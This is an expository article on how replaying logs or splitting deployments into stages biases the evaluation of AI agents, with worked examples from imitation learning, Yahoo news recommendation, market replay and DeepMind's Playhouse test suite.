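# Testing AI agents on replayed or divided deployment scenarios

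## What is lost when a deployment is replayed or divided

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions and receives new input after each one. Examples include a planner that steers a car, a recommender that picks articles for a reader, and a language model that answers customers. The direct way to learn how an agent will behave after release is to test it with real users or on real roads. Live tests are slow and expensive, they can hurt people, and they can't be repeated under exactly the same conditions.

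Instead of testing an agent in a real deployment, evaluators often replay situations from a log of the observations and actions recorded in an earlier one. Others use decomposition, which means dividing the deployment into scenarios, stages or components, testing the agent on each one alone, and recombining the results. In real use, people, vehicles and software respond to the agent, and the agent then responds to them. Either method can break this mutual dependence, which is called coupling.

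### A question nobody answered

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant, "I'm planning a trip, what should I pack?" Suppose the log shows an old assistant replying with a long general checklist, and the user complaining that it is too much for hand luggage. A company then tests a new assistant on the same conversation, and it asks where the user is going and in what season. The log contains no answer to that question, and the user's next message complains about a checklist that the new assistant never wrote.

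The evaluator can stop here and grade the question by itself, play the complaint anyway and see how the assistant handles a reply that doesn't follow from its question, or have something make up the missing answer. This is usually a user simulator, a program (now mostly a language model) that plays the human. Su and Healey used a cautious version of the third option in their experiments on financial questions. They gave their simulator, GPT-4o, the recorded clarifying question and its recorded answer. If the tested model's question meant the same as the recorded one, the simulator returned the recorded answer; otherwise it returned the word "irrelevant". This leaves the simulator little room to invent facts, but the model gets no useful answer to a sensible question that isn't in the log.

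Researchers usually grade conversational recommenders, systems that suggest items in a dialogue, one reply at a time. As Bernard and Balog (2025) describe in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, they cut a recorded dialogue after one of the user's turns, give the system everything up to that point, compare its next reply with the recorded one, and average the results over all the turns. In ReDial, a common collection of such dialogues, only one item counts as correct more than 80% of the time, so a system that suggests something else the user would have liked just as much gets no credit.

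Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a logged driving trajectory is one driver's path through one history of interaction. After a slight deviation from that path, the recorded future may no longer be feasible.

### Four tests, and what each one freezes

A little notation makes it easier to see what each test leaves out. Call the agent's actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and its observations o₁, o₂ and so on. Let hₜ be the history at step t, everything the agent has seen and done up to and including observation oₜ. The probability of a whole episode is then a product of alternating factors:

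P(episode) = q(o₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × q(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × q(o₃ | h₂, a₂) × …

Here π(action | history) is the probability that the agent picks a given action after a given history. Similarly, q(next observation | history, action) is the probability of what the agent observes next, and it covers everything outside the agent, such as the user's mood, the other drivers or the web server. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out the same alternation of action and response for the standard case where a current "state" replaces the whole history.

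The evaluator wants the average score over episodes that the new π and the real q produce together. The log holds episodes that the real q produced together with some older π. Swapping the agent changes more than the π factors, because each new action leads to a new history, and the evaluator then needs values of q at histories the log may not contain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this as a counterfactual query, a "what if" question put to data about something else. (There is a happy exception in news recommendation, where a log of randomly chosen articles can give the exact answer for one-step episodes.)

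Four kinds of test deal with the two factors in different ways.

| Test | What happens to π, the agent | What happens to q, the world |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | It acts on recorded histories only; the evaluator scores each output and throws it away | The log fixes every observation |
| Log replay with the agent moving | Its actions take effect on its own position or state | The log fixes everyone else; a simulator computes only the agent's own movement |
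| Closed-loop with reactive parties | Its actions take effect and shape what it sees next | A model that responds to the agent stands in for q |
| Live | Its actions take effect in the real setting | The real q, whatever it happens to be that day |

An open-loop test gives the evaluator separate π factors, each taken at a history that someone else produced, rather than their product. Log replay that lets the agent move closes only part of the loop, because the agent's actions change its own path but not anyone else's. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, it slows down on the simulated road, but the recorded car behind it continues along its old path and hits it. The tested car then appears to be at fault for a crash that an ordinary driver behind it would have avoided.

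Simulated parties that react to the agent remove that problem, but the result then depends on how well the model of q resembles q. Frozen data are also a model of q, one in which the user says the same thing whatever the agent says. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes testing on a fixed collection as a simple form of user simulation.

Evaluators also run these tests one after another within a single episode. They may keep the first part of the episode (the prefix) exactly as logged and let the agent act from a chosen moment (the takeover point). Nothing responds to the agent before the takeover point. What happens afterwards depends on which of the four tests they use for the rest of the episode.

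Guan and colleagues describe the trade-offs between ways of testing driving agents. Open-loop matching needs little computation at scale and is easy to reproduce, but it cannot measure how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop simulation can, but it introduces random variation, heavy computation and a gap between simulated and real roads. Replaying real sensor logs with non-reactive traffic provides scale and realistic images, but the traffic does not respond to the agent. Live testing has a limit too. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) notes that observing users of a running search engine or similar service cannot evaluate a system that has not yet launched.

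### Why small errors grow

An agent can have a high open-loop score, picking the right action on 99.9% of recorded states, and still do badly over a whole episode, because one mistake can lead to more. A small error puts the agent in a state slightly outside the recordings. If it learned from similar recordings, it is probably worse at handling that state, so it errs again and drifts further. This is compounding error, a form of distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in the test data and those the agent meets or brings about.

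The classic result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imperfect copying can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

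J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost over an episode of T steps, π* is the expert, and ε is the learner's error rate. The bound assumes that no single step costs less than 0 or more than 1, and in its basic form that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. It takes ε as an average over the states the *expert* visits, which is just what an open-loop test measures. And it gives the learner no credit for recovering.

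Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain why the loss can grow with the square of the episode length. If the agent errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Suppose it never recovers and loses 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t to the end of the episode. Summed over t, the expected loss is at most T or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 0.055 over 10 steps and about 4.9 over 100 steps. The loss is nearly ninety times larger for an episode ten times longer, while the open-loop score is 99.9% in both cases. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the 100-step loss would be 0.1.

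That is the worst case, and real systems often do better. Ross and colleagues show that if one wrong action never adds more than u to the expert's remaining cost, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T when u stays small. For example, u stays small for a car that can steer back into its lane after a wobble. But the ε in this bound is an error rate on the states the *learner* visits, which cannot be measured from a log of the expert.

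Later work has shown that error can grow more slowly or more quickly than the square of the episode's length. Foster and colleagues proved that growth can be linear when the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same policy at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss (a penalty on giving the expert's action low probability). In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the reward lost once rewards were rescaled for length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), however, found strong dependence on length in similar tasks, and suggests that it arises when the learner's model cannot represent the expert. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a smooth, deterministic learner's error when acting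 can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the episode's length, even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a general bound in which the shortfall is at most C(H) × ε, where H is the length of the episode and C(H) describes how fast errors build up in that environment. An open-loop test estimates ε but gives no information about C(H), which may be anything from harmless to ruinous.

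Language models show a related effect in text. The simplest calculation for a long task assumes that each step succeeds independently with probability p and that a single error makes the whole task fail, so t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, the chance of success drops to half after about 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the independence assumption with a repetitive task in which the model looks up a number in a dictionary given in the prompt and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors on the first step, yet within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. The researchers then rewrote the models' histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a history held, the worse the models did at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but largely not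 with models that reason at length before they answer.

If a test's recorded prefix is someone else's clean work, the agent starts from a tidier history than it would have produced itself, and a model with this weakness will score too high. The size of the error probably varies a good deal from task to task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a plain written counter worked in its runs where the running sum had failed, and attributes this to the counter needing only a +1 at each step.

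### Multiplying stages

Evaluators can avoid running a long episode by testing its stages separately and multiplying the success rates. For two stages, the result is sound if the stage 2 tests start from the states the agent would reach by completing stage 1, but often they don't.

Take a task in two stages. Stage 1 ends in a good state 60% of the time and in a poor state 30% of the time, and it fails outright in the remaining 10%. Think of a coding agent that has to find a bug and then repair it: it may find the exact line, or only the right file, or nothing. Stage 2 succeeds 90% of the time from a good state and 30% of the time from a poor one. The true rate of success is

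0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63.

An evaluator who tests the stages separately will probably count both good and poor endings to stage 1 as passes, since neither is a failure, and so record a pass rate of 0.9. She then builds neat starting points for stage 2, and the agent succeeds from those 90% of the time. She therefore estimates an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Each measurement is correct on its own. A third of the runs that pass stage 1 reach stage 2 in a poor state, where the pass rate is 0.3 rather than 0.9. The overall stage 2 pass rate is therefore ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.7, and multiplying it by the stage 1 rate of 0.9 recovers the full-run rate of 0.63. Evaluators can fix the error by starting stage 2 from states that the agent itself handed over, in the proportions in which it hands them over. That works only if "good" and "poor" capture everything in the handover that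 matters for stage 2. It also requires collecting handovers for each new agent, which removes much of the saving.

Su and Healey split each ambiguous question into a decision (ask or answer) and a final answer, and they scored the final answer only when the model had made the right decision. After fine-tuning, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters decided correctly on 68% of ambiguous questions and then answered correctly in 28% of those cases. The product, 19%, matches the overall rate they report because the second rate comes from cases that the model reached by its own choices. Scoring answers given after a perfect recorded clarification would measure something different. Where each stage starts also matters for milestone scores on long agent tasks.

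A bad split can also rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent ends stage 1 in a good state 50% of the time, ends it in a poor state 45% of the time, and fails 5% of the time, with the same stage 2 rates as before. Its stage 1 pass rate is 0.95, so the careless product is 0.855, higher than the first agent's 0.81. But its true rate is 0.45 + 0.135 = 0.585, which is lower than the first agent's true rate.

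### Fidelity, reproducibility and coupling

People often call a test "realistic" or "rigorous" and mean several things at once. It helps to keep three of them apart.

Fidelity is how closely the test reproduces the situations and responses of the real deployment. Reproducibility is how closely the results agree when the same evaluator or another one repeats the test. Coupling, defined earlier, is primarily a property of the deployment and varies widely between deployments, so the question for a test is how much of that coupling it preserves. A program that sorts scanned letters by postcode does not change the next letter, so a test that replays a log of old letters loses no coupling. A program that haggles over prices, however, changes nearly everything the other side says.

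A test can have fidelity, coupling or repeatability without having all three. Camera footage replayed to a driving planner shows real streets faithfully and is the same on every run, but it has no coupling. A crude scripted customer who reacts to every message has coupling but very little fidelity. A live trial has full fidelity and coupling, but its result may differ next month because the users have changed.

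Reproducibility is the easiest of the three to buy, and it is easy to take for accuracy. The error of any estimate has two parts. Random error (variance) comes from chance in the particular runs, and it shrinks as the runs add up. Bias is the distance between the value the test settles on in the long run and the value the evaluator wanted. If the runs are independent,

mean squared error = bias² + variance of one run / n

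and the number of runs, n, appears only in the second term.

In the two-stage example, running each stage more times from the evaluator's neat starting points reduces the random error in her estimate but not the bias. With 10 runs of each stage, the standard error of her product is about 0.12, and a rough 95% interval extends down to 0.57, so it happens to include the true value of 0.63. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is about 0.04, and the interval no longer includes the true value. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.004, but her estimate of 0.81 is still 0.18 too high. A deterministic replay of a fixed log is the extreme case, since it returns the same number each time, with no random spread and the same bias.

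### Getting the order right

Faced with a bias they cannot remove, evaluators often retreat to a smaller claim: the test may give the wrong rates, but it puts the agents in the right order. The usual measure of this is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how far two tests agree on the order of the same agents. Spearman's version, rho, works as follows. Rank the n agents by each test, take the difference d between the two ranks of each agent, and compute

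rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

(This form assumes no ties.) Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With four agents, swapping the top two gives 0.8.

Suppose four agents succeed in real use at rates of 0.63, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.40, and a replay test scores them 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70. The rank correlation, rho, is 1 because the order is the same. A developer who only has to choose among the four can safely use the replay. But a developer who has promised not to release any agent that fails more than a quarter of the time would release the top two, which actually fail 37% and 45% of the time. Rho stays the same under any distortion that preserves the order, however large, so a replay can rank agents correctly without predicting their success rates.

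Even the weaker claim needs care, because with four agents, luck alone produces a perfect order once in 24 tries. A high rho across a mix of good and terrible agents is also weak evidence that the test can rank two neighbouring versions of one product, which is often the comparison the developer has to make. The ranking holds only if the test inflates all agents' scores by a similar amount. The two-stage test gave a larger boost to the agent that so often handed over poor states.

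Bernard and Balog compared the published performance scores of nine conversational recommenders with the satisfaction of real users who had tried and rated them. They describe the disconnect as striking. The usual measure, whether the recorded item appears among the system's top suggestions, failed to capture how useful people found the systems. User simulators offered a partial remedy. One built on a language model was more reliable than an older rule-based design, but it still had trouble reproducing users' ranking of a diverse set of systems.

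## News recommendation: when replaying a log gives the exact answer

In 2009 Yahoo's front page featured one large story at a time. Editors kept a pool of about 20 articles, which they refreshed every hour, and a program chose which one to show each visitor. The program's log recorded whether the visitor clicked on that article, but it could not record whether she would have clicked on any of the others.

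Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, found a way round this gap without simulating any readers. Yahoo showed one group of visitors articles picked at random from the pool. The evaluator then runs a new policy over that group's log. (A policy is a rule for choosing an article, given the visitor's features and the results of earlier choices.)

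1. Start with an empty history and a count of zero clicks.
2. Take the next event in the log, which holds the visitor's features (age, gender and so on), the article on display and whether she clicked.
3. Give the policy the features and its history so far, and see which article it picks.
4. If the pick matches the article on display, add the event to the history and any click to the count. If not, discard the event and leave the history as it was.
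5. Stop after T matches and divide the clicks by T.

### Why the kept events look like live ones

The obvious worry is selection. The evaluator keeps only the visits where the policy agreed with the log, and these might be unusual visits. Random display rules that out. Let D(x, r) be the probability that the next visitor has features x and would respond to the K articles with clicks r. Whichever article the policy picks for her, the log shows that same article with probability 1/K, regardless of x and r. Therefore

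P(x, r | kept) = D(x, r) × (1/K) / (1/K) = D(x, r).

A filter that keeps every kind of visitor at the same rate doesn't change the mix of visitors, so the first kept event has the same distribution as a live visit. The policy's history doesn't include discarded events, so the same argument applies to the second kept event given the first, and so on. Li and colleagues conclude that any history of T events is exactly as probable in the replay as in live use. This holds even for policies that learn from clicks as they go.

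The method needs a lot of data. With K articles to choose from, a replay needs KT logged events, on average, to collect T matches. With 20 articles, a million logged visits yield about 50,000 matches. If the policy's true click rate is 5%, the standard error from 50,000 matches is about 0.1 percentage points, which is good enough for most decisions. A shop with 10,000 products would get only about 100 matches from the same million visits.

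An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one run. Li and colleagues give the example of a policy choosing between two articles, one that everybody clicks and one that nobody does. It picks one permanently based on a feature of its first visitor that is equally likely to take either of two values. Its expected click rate is 0.5, but every replay returns 0 or 1, however long the log. For a policy that doesn't learn, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of events. The estimates also varied little when Li and colleagues replayed three learning algorithms 100 times each on random halves of a log of four million visits, with a standard deviation of at most 2.4% of the mean.

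### The check against live click rates

For ten days in November 2009, one group of live visitors saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, with estimates updated every five minutes. The researchers extracted that sequence of choices and replayed it over about 40 million events from the random group. The replayed and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views and for each day overall.

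The researchers first had to correct for repeated views. A leading article stayed up for some time, so live visitors saw it repeatedly, while visitors in the random group seldom saw the same story twice running. People are probably less likely to click on a story they have already passed over, so even on a news page, earlier views slightly affected later clicks. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of one article by one person as a single visit.

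The second, harder check used three recommenders that learned from clicks. One served the most popular article overall, another served the most popular article within each of 18 age and gender groups, and the third used a statistical model of the visitor to choose an article for them. Yahoo's live site also followed business rules that the log didn't record, such as forcing an article onto the page for a certain period. These rules raised or lowered live click rates from day to day, so the researchers divided each recommender's replay estimate by its live rate and checked whether two recommenders had the same ratio on the same day.

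The fitted line for the first two recommenders had a slope of 1.019, and the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.056, over 16 days with about two million views a day in each group. For the first recommender and the personalised one, over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.113 and the standard deviation of the residuals was 0.075. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares models reliably, and they attribute the remaining differences to the business rules and to technical factors such as delayed model updates.

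If the fitted line passes near the origin, its slope of 1.113 means that replay inflated one recommender's score by about 11% relative to the other's. In the 100-run experiment, the best of the three algorithms beat the worst by less than 10%, so an 11% distortion could reverse such a ranking.

### What the proof requires

The logging program must choose articles at random, with known probabilities, and every article the new policy might pick must have some chance of being chosen. The simple version above also requires these probabilities to be equal.

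The other requirement is that visitors arrive independently from one fixed distribution, and that each choice the program makes affects only the current visitor's click, not who arrives later or what they like. In the notation of the previous section, q for the next visitor does not depend on the history.

Yahoo met the first condition by design but the second only roughly, since old stories left the pool and new ones entered. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) argues that this turnover matters a great deal for policies that learn. A news story lasts from a few hours to two days, and its click rate falls throughout. A replay that discards 19 events in 20 gives the policy only a twentieth of the visits to learn from before each story expires, as though time ran 20 times faster. A longer log doesn't help, because the extra events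 concern different stories. The paper suggests that this probably explains why an algorithm that ignored visitors' features won a news recommendation contest scored by replay on Yahoo data. The objection mostly doesn't apply to fixed policies, because they don't learn during the replay.

### Logs with unequal probabilities

Few companies want to show a large group of customers random items. If the log favours some items but records the probabilities, the evaluator can reweight the events instead of discarding them. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the standard formula for this importance weighting:

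V = (1/n) × Σₖ [ν(aₖ | xₖ) / μ(aₖ | xₖ)] × rₖ

Here n is the number of logged events, xₖ the visitor's features, aₖ the item on display and rₖ the reward (1 for a click). The old policy showed that item with probability μ, and the new one would show it with probability ν. Suppose the old policy showed article A nine times in ten and B once in ten, and the new policy always picks B. Each B event then gets a weight of 10 and each A event a weight of 0. The estimate is unbiased because the old policy produces an event with probability μ and the weight divides by μ, so μ cancels.

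The weights can make the estimate unreliable when μ is small. If B appeared once in 1,000 visits, a single chance click would count 1,000 times, and if B never appeared, no weight could make up for the missing data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) therefore sets the logging probabilities before data collection to minimise the expected squared error of the later estimate. (Off-policy evaluation means judging one policy from data that another produced.) Some companies only have logs from a ranking program that made no random choices. For these, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes weights built from the probability that a user clicks each item under the old and new rankings. The method relies on the randomness in people's clicks, but the evaluator usually has to estimate the click probabilities from the same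 log.

### Five matches in a row

A news visit is an episode of one step. When the policy's pick doesn't match the log, the evaluator can move on to the next visitor, whom the mismatch didn't affect. In a conversation like the earlier one about packing, one mismatch makes the rest of the logged episode unusable.

If a log was recorded by choosing uniformly at random among 10 options at each step, a deterministic policy matches it five times in a row in about one of every 100,000 episodes. A million logged episodes therefore contain about ten full matches. By contrast, when each visit is a separate one-step event, collecting five matches takes about 50 events. A language model chooses among whole passages of text at each step, so exact matches hardly ever occur.

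Importance weighting has the same problem because the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. In this example, one episode in 100,000 gets a weight of 100,000 and the others get zero. The weights have a mean of 1, as they should, but a variance of Kᵀ − 1, where T is now the number of steps in the episode.

The mean square of the product of the weights grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the two policies are fairly similar. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two options with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the first 75% of the time. The weight at each step is then 1.5 or 0.5, with a mean square of 1.25. The mean square of the product is about 87 over 20 steps and about 70,000 over 50.

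Doubly robust estimators remove some of the variance. The evaluator first fits a model that predicts the reward for each visitor and item. She averages its predictions for the new policy's choices, then adds a correction in which the importance weights multiply only the model's errors on logged events. If an event with weight 20 has a reward of 0.7 and the model predicted 0.65, the weight multiplies 0.05 instead of 0.7. The method is called doubly robust because, as Dudík and colleagues show, the estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are right. The variance falls less for clicks, because each reward is either 0 or 1. With 20 equally likely articles and a 5% click rate for every visitor, even a perfect model cuts the variance by only about 5%. When the log never contains an action, the estimate for that action depends entirely on the reward model. The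 formula also takes its visitors from the log and assumes that earlier choices didn't influence them, so it can't correct the estimate if they did. Versions for longer episodes exist, but Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) note in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* that their variance generally still grows exponentially with length unless the log captures every state that carries effects forward.

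### Orders that move the price

Traders often test a strategy on recorded prices before risking money on it. The second condition fails here because a large order changes the market for everyone who trades afterwards. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019), Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues placed large orders both in a replayed market and in one with simulated traders who react.

The researchers replayed an hour of recorded trading, with 86,615 order events. A simulated exchange matched the tested trader's order against the recorded ones, so a purchase used up shares on offer, but the recorded traders still submitted the same orders as on the original day. The researchers made 100 purchases and 100 sales, each in a separate run and each twice the size of the best standing offer. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its original path, returning fully after the sales and coming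 close after the purchases.

In the interactive version, 100 simple simulated traders bought and sold partly at random, guided by noisy estimates of what the stock was worth. The tested trader took every offer within 1% of the best price. The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the big order and once without, so that any difference came from the order. Over 100 pairs, the price moved to a new level and stayed there. The simulated traders who had dealt with the tested trader now held different amounts of stock and valued further shares differently. Some also accepted the going price to be sure of a trade, so they acted on the shifted price.

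A pension fund that used the replay to plan the sale of a large holding in slices would probably expect too much money, because the replayed price recovers between slices. The size of the error is unclear, since the two experiments used different order sizes and clocks, and the simulated traders were crude. Balch and colleagues say that a lasting effect fits existing models of price impact more closely, but they don't claim that either method is more realistic. Nobody can observe how a real market would have moved without the order, so they had no equivalent of Yahoo's live click rates to check against.

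### Readers who adapt

Recommenders also change the people they serve, usually more slowly than a large order moves a price. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) acknowledges that even an offline evaluation with perfect data may miss feedback loops and long-term satisfaction. The recommender changes too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform temporarily promoted reminder videos late at night. Users' responses could enter the data the recommender learned from and so change what it showed them after the campaign ended.

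Some recent methods model the adaptation. Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, consider a bank whose customers adjust their finances to qualify for a loan. The bank tells rejected applicants which changes would improve their odds, and sees their figures before and after. It uses these pairs to estimate how hard people find it to change, predicts who would apply under a different lending rule, and feeds that prediction into a doubly robust estimate. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that applicants consider only the suggested changes and that their sensitivity to the difficulty of changing follows a particular bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale.

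To keep the variance down, Qiu and colleagues estimate how the long-run behaviour of Uber's food delivery customers would change if late deliveries became slightly more or less common, rather than what a wholly new policy would achieve. Their method allows each customer to have hidden beliefs that shift with experience. It assumes that delays are effectively random once the recorded details of the order are known, and that the effects of delays fade. In a simulator, the method correctly predicted the results of long experiments, but Uber's own results are confidential.

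Live tests can suffer from the same problem. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games company Roblox, point out that when a small share of users gets a new recommender, creators still tailor their content to the old one. They define the bias as the effect measured at that share minus the effect of a full launch, and expect it usually to favour the old system. They describe a redesigned thumbnail that made no significant difference in two rounds of live tests but improved results after launch, perhaps because creators had reworked their images to suit it. They give no figures, and the improvement could have other causes. If Zheng and Zhao are right about this bias, even the live click rates that Li and colleagues used as their standard are an imperfect guide to a full launch, because each recommender served only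 a fraction of Yahoo's visitors.

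## DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite: replay first, then hand over control

On Yahoo's front page, a log of random choices was enough for testing because each visit was a single step. A robot that fetches a ball from a shelf takes hundreds of small actions, and no log holds the results of every sequence it might try. If the room is a simulation, however, a computer can work out the result of any action, including actions nobody took in the recording, but not what a person in the room would say or do next.

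In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the Standardised Test Suite around this difference. They replayed recordings of two people in a simulated house up to a chosen moment, then gave an agent control of one of the two characters. Their agents had between 16 million and 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is tiny by today's standards, so the scores are out of date. The comparison with live testing is still useful because the team ran both kinds of test on the same agents.

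### Setters, solvers and three older tests

The simulated house, called the Playhouse, has several rooms of furniture, toys and household objects, and its layout changes from episode to episode. One player, the setter, types requests and questions. The other, the solver, steers a virtual robot to carry out the requests and types answers to the questions. Setters often improvised from a prompt, so "Ask the other player to bring you something" might become "Hand me the red object from the shelf." *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes 2.94 years of recorded play, which the team used to train an agent, MIA, to imitate human solvers.

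The team's standard for judging an agent was live evaluation, in which a person played the setter and the agent played the solver. Each agent needed about 2,200 five-minute episodes on average, with about 3.5 instructions in each, or roughly 180 hours of play and 7,700 instructions in total. The team wanted to compare hundreds of agents.

The least demanding alternative was an open-loop test, in which the evaluator feeds the agent a recorded episode and computes the average log probability it assigned to the human solver's actions. This average is a poor guide to success because most of the recorded actions are "do nothing", and each of those counts as much as the moment when the solver grasps the right object. At 15 actions a second, a 40-second task has 600 steps, so an agent that halves the probability of the one crucial grasp lowers its average log probability by only about 0.001. *Imitating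 Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the project's first paper, had already reported that agents that practised by interacting predicted recorded human actions less well than agents that only copied, but did better at the tasks.

The team also wrote scripted tasks, such as "place a duck on top of the table", with a program to check the result. The agent acts freely in these tests, but the programmer has to decide in advance how high an object must rise to count as lifted, and whether that height depends on the object. Open questions such as "what are you looking at right now" are even harder to check with a program. Developers can also build an agent that excels at a few scripted tasks and is useless at others.

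### From recording to verdict

Each scenario in the suite has a context period, a takeover point and a continuation of fixed length. During the context period, the simulator plays the recording and forces the agent to repeat the human solver's actions. The agent receives the recorded images and text, so its memory fills with an episode it didn't choose. From the takeover point on, the agent chooses its own actions, and the simulator computes and records their effects.

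In one scenario, the setter typed "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". In a successful continuation, the agent picked up a pillow and touched the correct candle with it. In a failed one, it picked up the yellow candle and used it to touch a cushion. An annotator skims the video of each continuation and marks the first success or failure, whichever comes first. The agent's score is the percentage of continuations that succeed.

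The takeover point determines how much of the task the agent has to do. The agent may take over when the setter gives the instruction, or later, for instance after the human solver has reached the right shelf. A late takeover isolates a particular skill, but it brings back the problem of neat starting points from the two-stage example.

For the first version, the team chose 16 categories of behaviour, such as lifting objects, arranging them and answering yes/no questions. They searched a month of recordings that they had kept out of the training data and picked ten scenarios for each category, some easy and some hard. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, producing 1,600 continuations per agent.

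Repeating a scenario averages out the luck in the agent's choices and a little randomness in the simulated physics, but it doesn't add new situations. With a success rate of 70%, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points if all 1,600 results were independent. If the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 160 results, and the standard error would be about 3.6 points. The standard error for predicting success on new instructions is somewhere between the two. The problem is smaller when comparing two agents, since both face the same scenarios.

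### How well the suite matched live evaluation

| Test | What responds to the agent | Who or what judges success | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live evaluation | The simulated house and a person | The person giving the instructions | – |
| Standardised Test Suite | The simulated house | People watching recordings | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks | The simulated house | A program | 0.64 |
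| Log probabilities | Nothing | Comparison with recorded actions | 0.46 |

The open-loop measure came last, which is consistent with the argument about compounding error. But the simulated house responds to the agent in both the scripted tasks and the suite, so that feedback cannot explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.81. The gap is more likely because the suite uses instructions people really gave and has people judge the results.

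The gap is also less certain than it looks. The p-values that Abramson and colleagues report are consistent with a sample of about 20 agents. For a sample of that size, a rough 95% interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.55 to 0.93, which includes 0.64. The agents' scores on the suite also covered a range of about 70 percentage points, and some agents were versions that the team had deliberately weakened by removing their vision or most of their training data. A high correlation across such a varied group is weaker evidence for comparisons between similar agents.

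Abramson and colleagues point out that evaluators can add or remove scenarios to bring the suite's results closer to those of live evaluation. That would raise the correlation for the agents used to pick the scenarios, but evaluators would need to test new agents to find out whether the suite had really improved.

The suite cut the human hours needed to evaluate each agent by a factor of more than six, because skimming a video takes less time than inventing an instruction and waiting for an agent to carry it out. The team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer annotators.

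To measure how often annotators made mistakes, the team mixed in reference episodes with known answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true successes and on true failures, was close to 90%. Abramson and colleagues conclude that rating errors add little variance, but they can still add bias. If annotators are right 90% of the time about both successes and failures, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 82%, while one that succeeds half the time still scores 50%. The errors preserve the agents' ranking but shrink the gap between their scores by a fifth.

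Human scores were an even rougher baseline. Annotators averaged about 73% on the scenarios, although experts scored close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts marked as failures. In 25 of them the player hadn't tried, and in 41 the problem was the rating, because the rater made a mistake, applied too strict a standard or had to judge an ambiguous answer. Matching the average human score on this suite therefore means matching a score lowered by idle players and unfair ratings.

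Scoring each category separately also exposed agents that guessed. A version of MIA without vision did reasonably well on questions, probably because many had only a few likely answers, but it almost completely failed to follow instructions.

### When human testers go easy on weak agents

Abramson and colleagues noticed that people in live evaluations gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. They don't report how large the shift was, but even a moderate one can distort a comparison between agents.

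Suppose a strong agent completes 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent completes 70% and 30%. On an even mix of easy and hard requests, they score 75% and 50%. If testers lower their expectations of the weak agent and give it easy requests 80% of the time, its score rises to 62%, and the gap falls from 25 points to 13. In an extreme case, if 90% of the strong agent's requests are hard and 90% of the weak agent's are easy, the weak agent outscores the strong one, 66% to 63%.

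When a person instructed an agent live, they could judge its ability and give a weaker agent easier requests. This was a confound, because the difficulty of the test depended on the ability it was supposed to measure. Replaying fixed instructions removed the confound by giving every agent the same request in the same room. News recommendation didn't have this problem, because a visitor to Yahoo's page had no chance to judge the recommender's ability and adjust their clicks to it.

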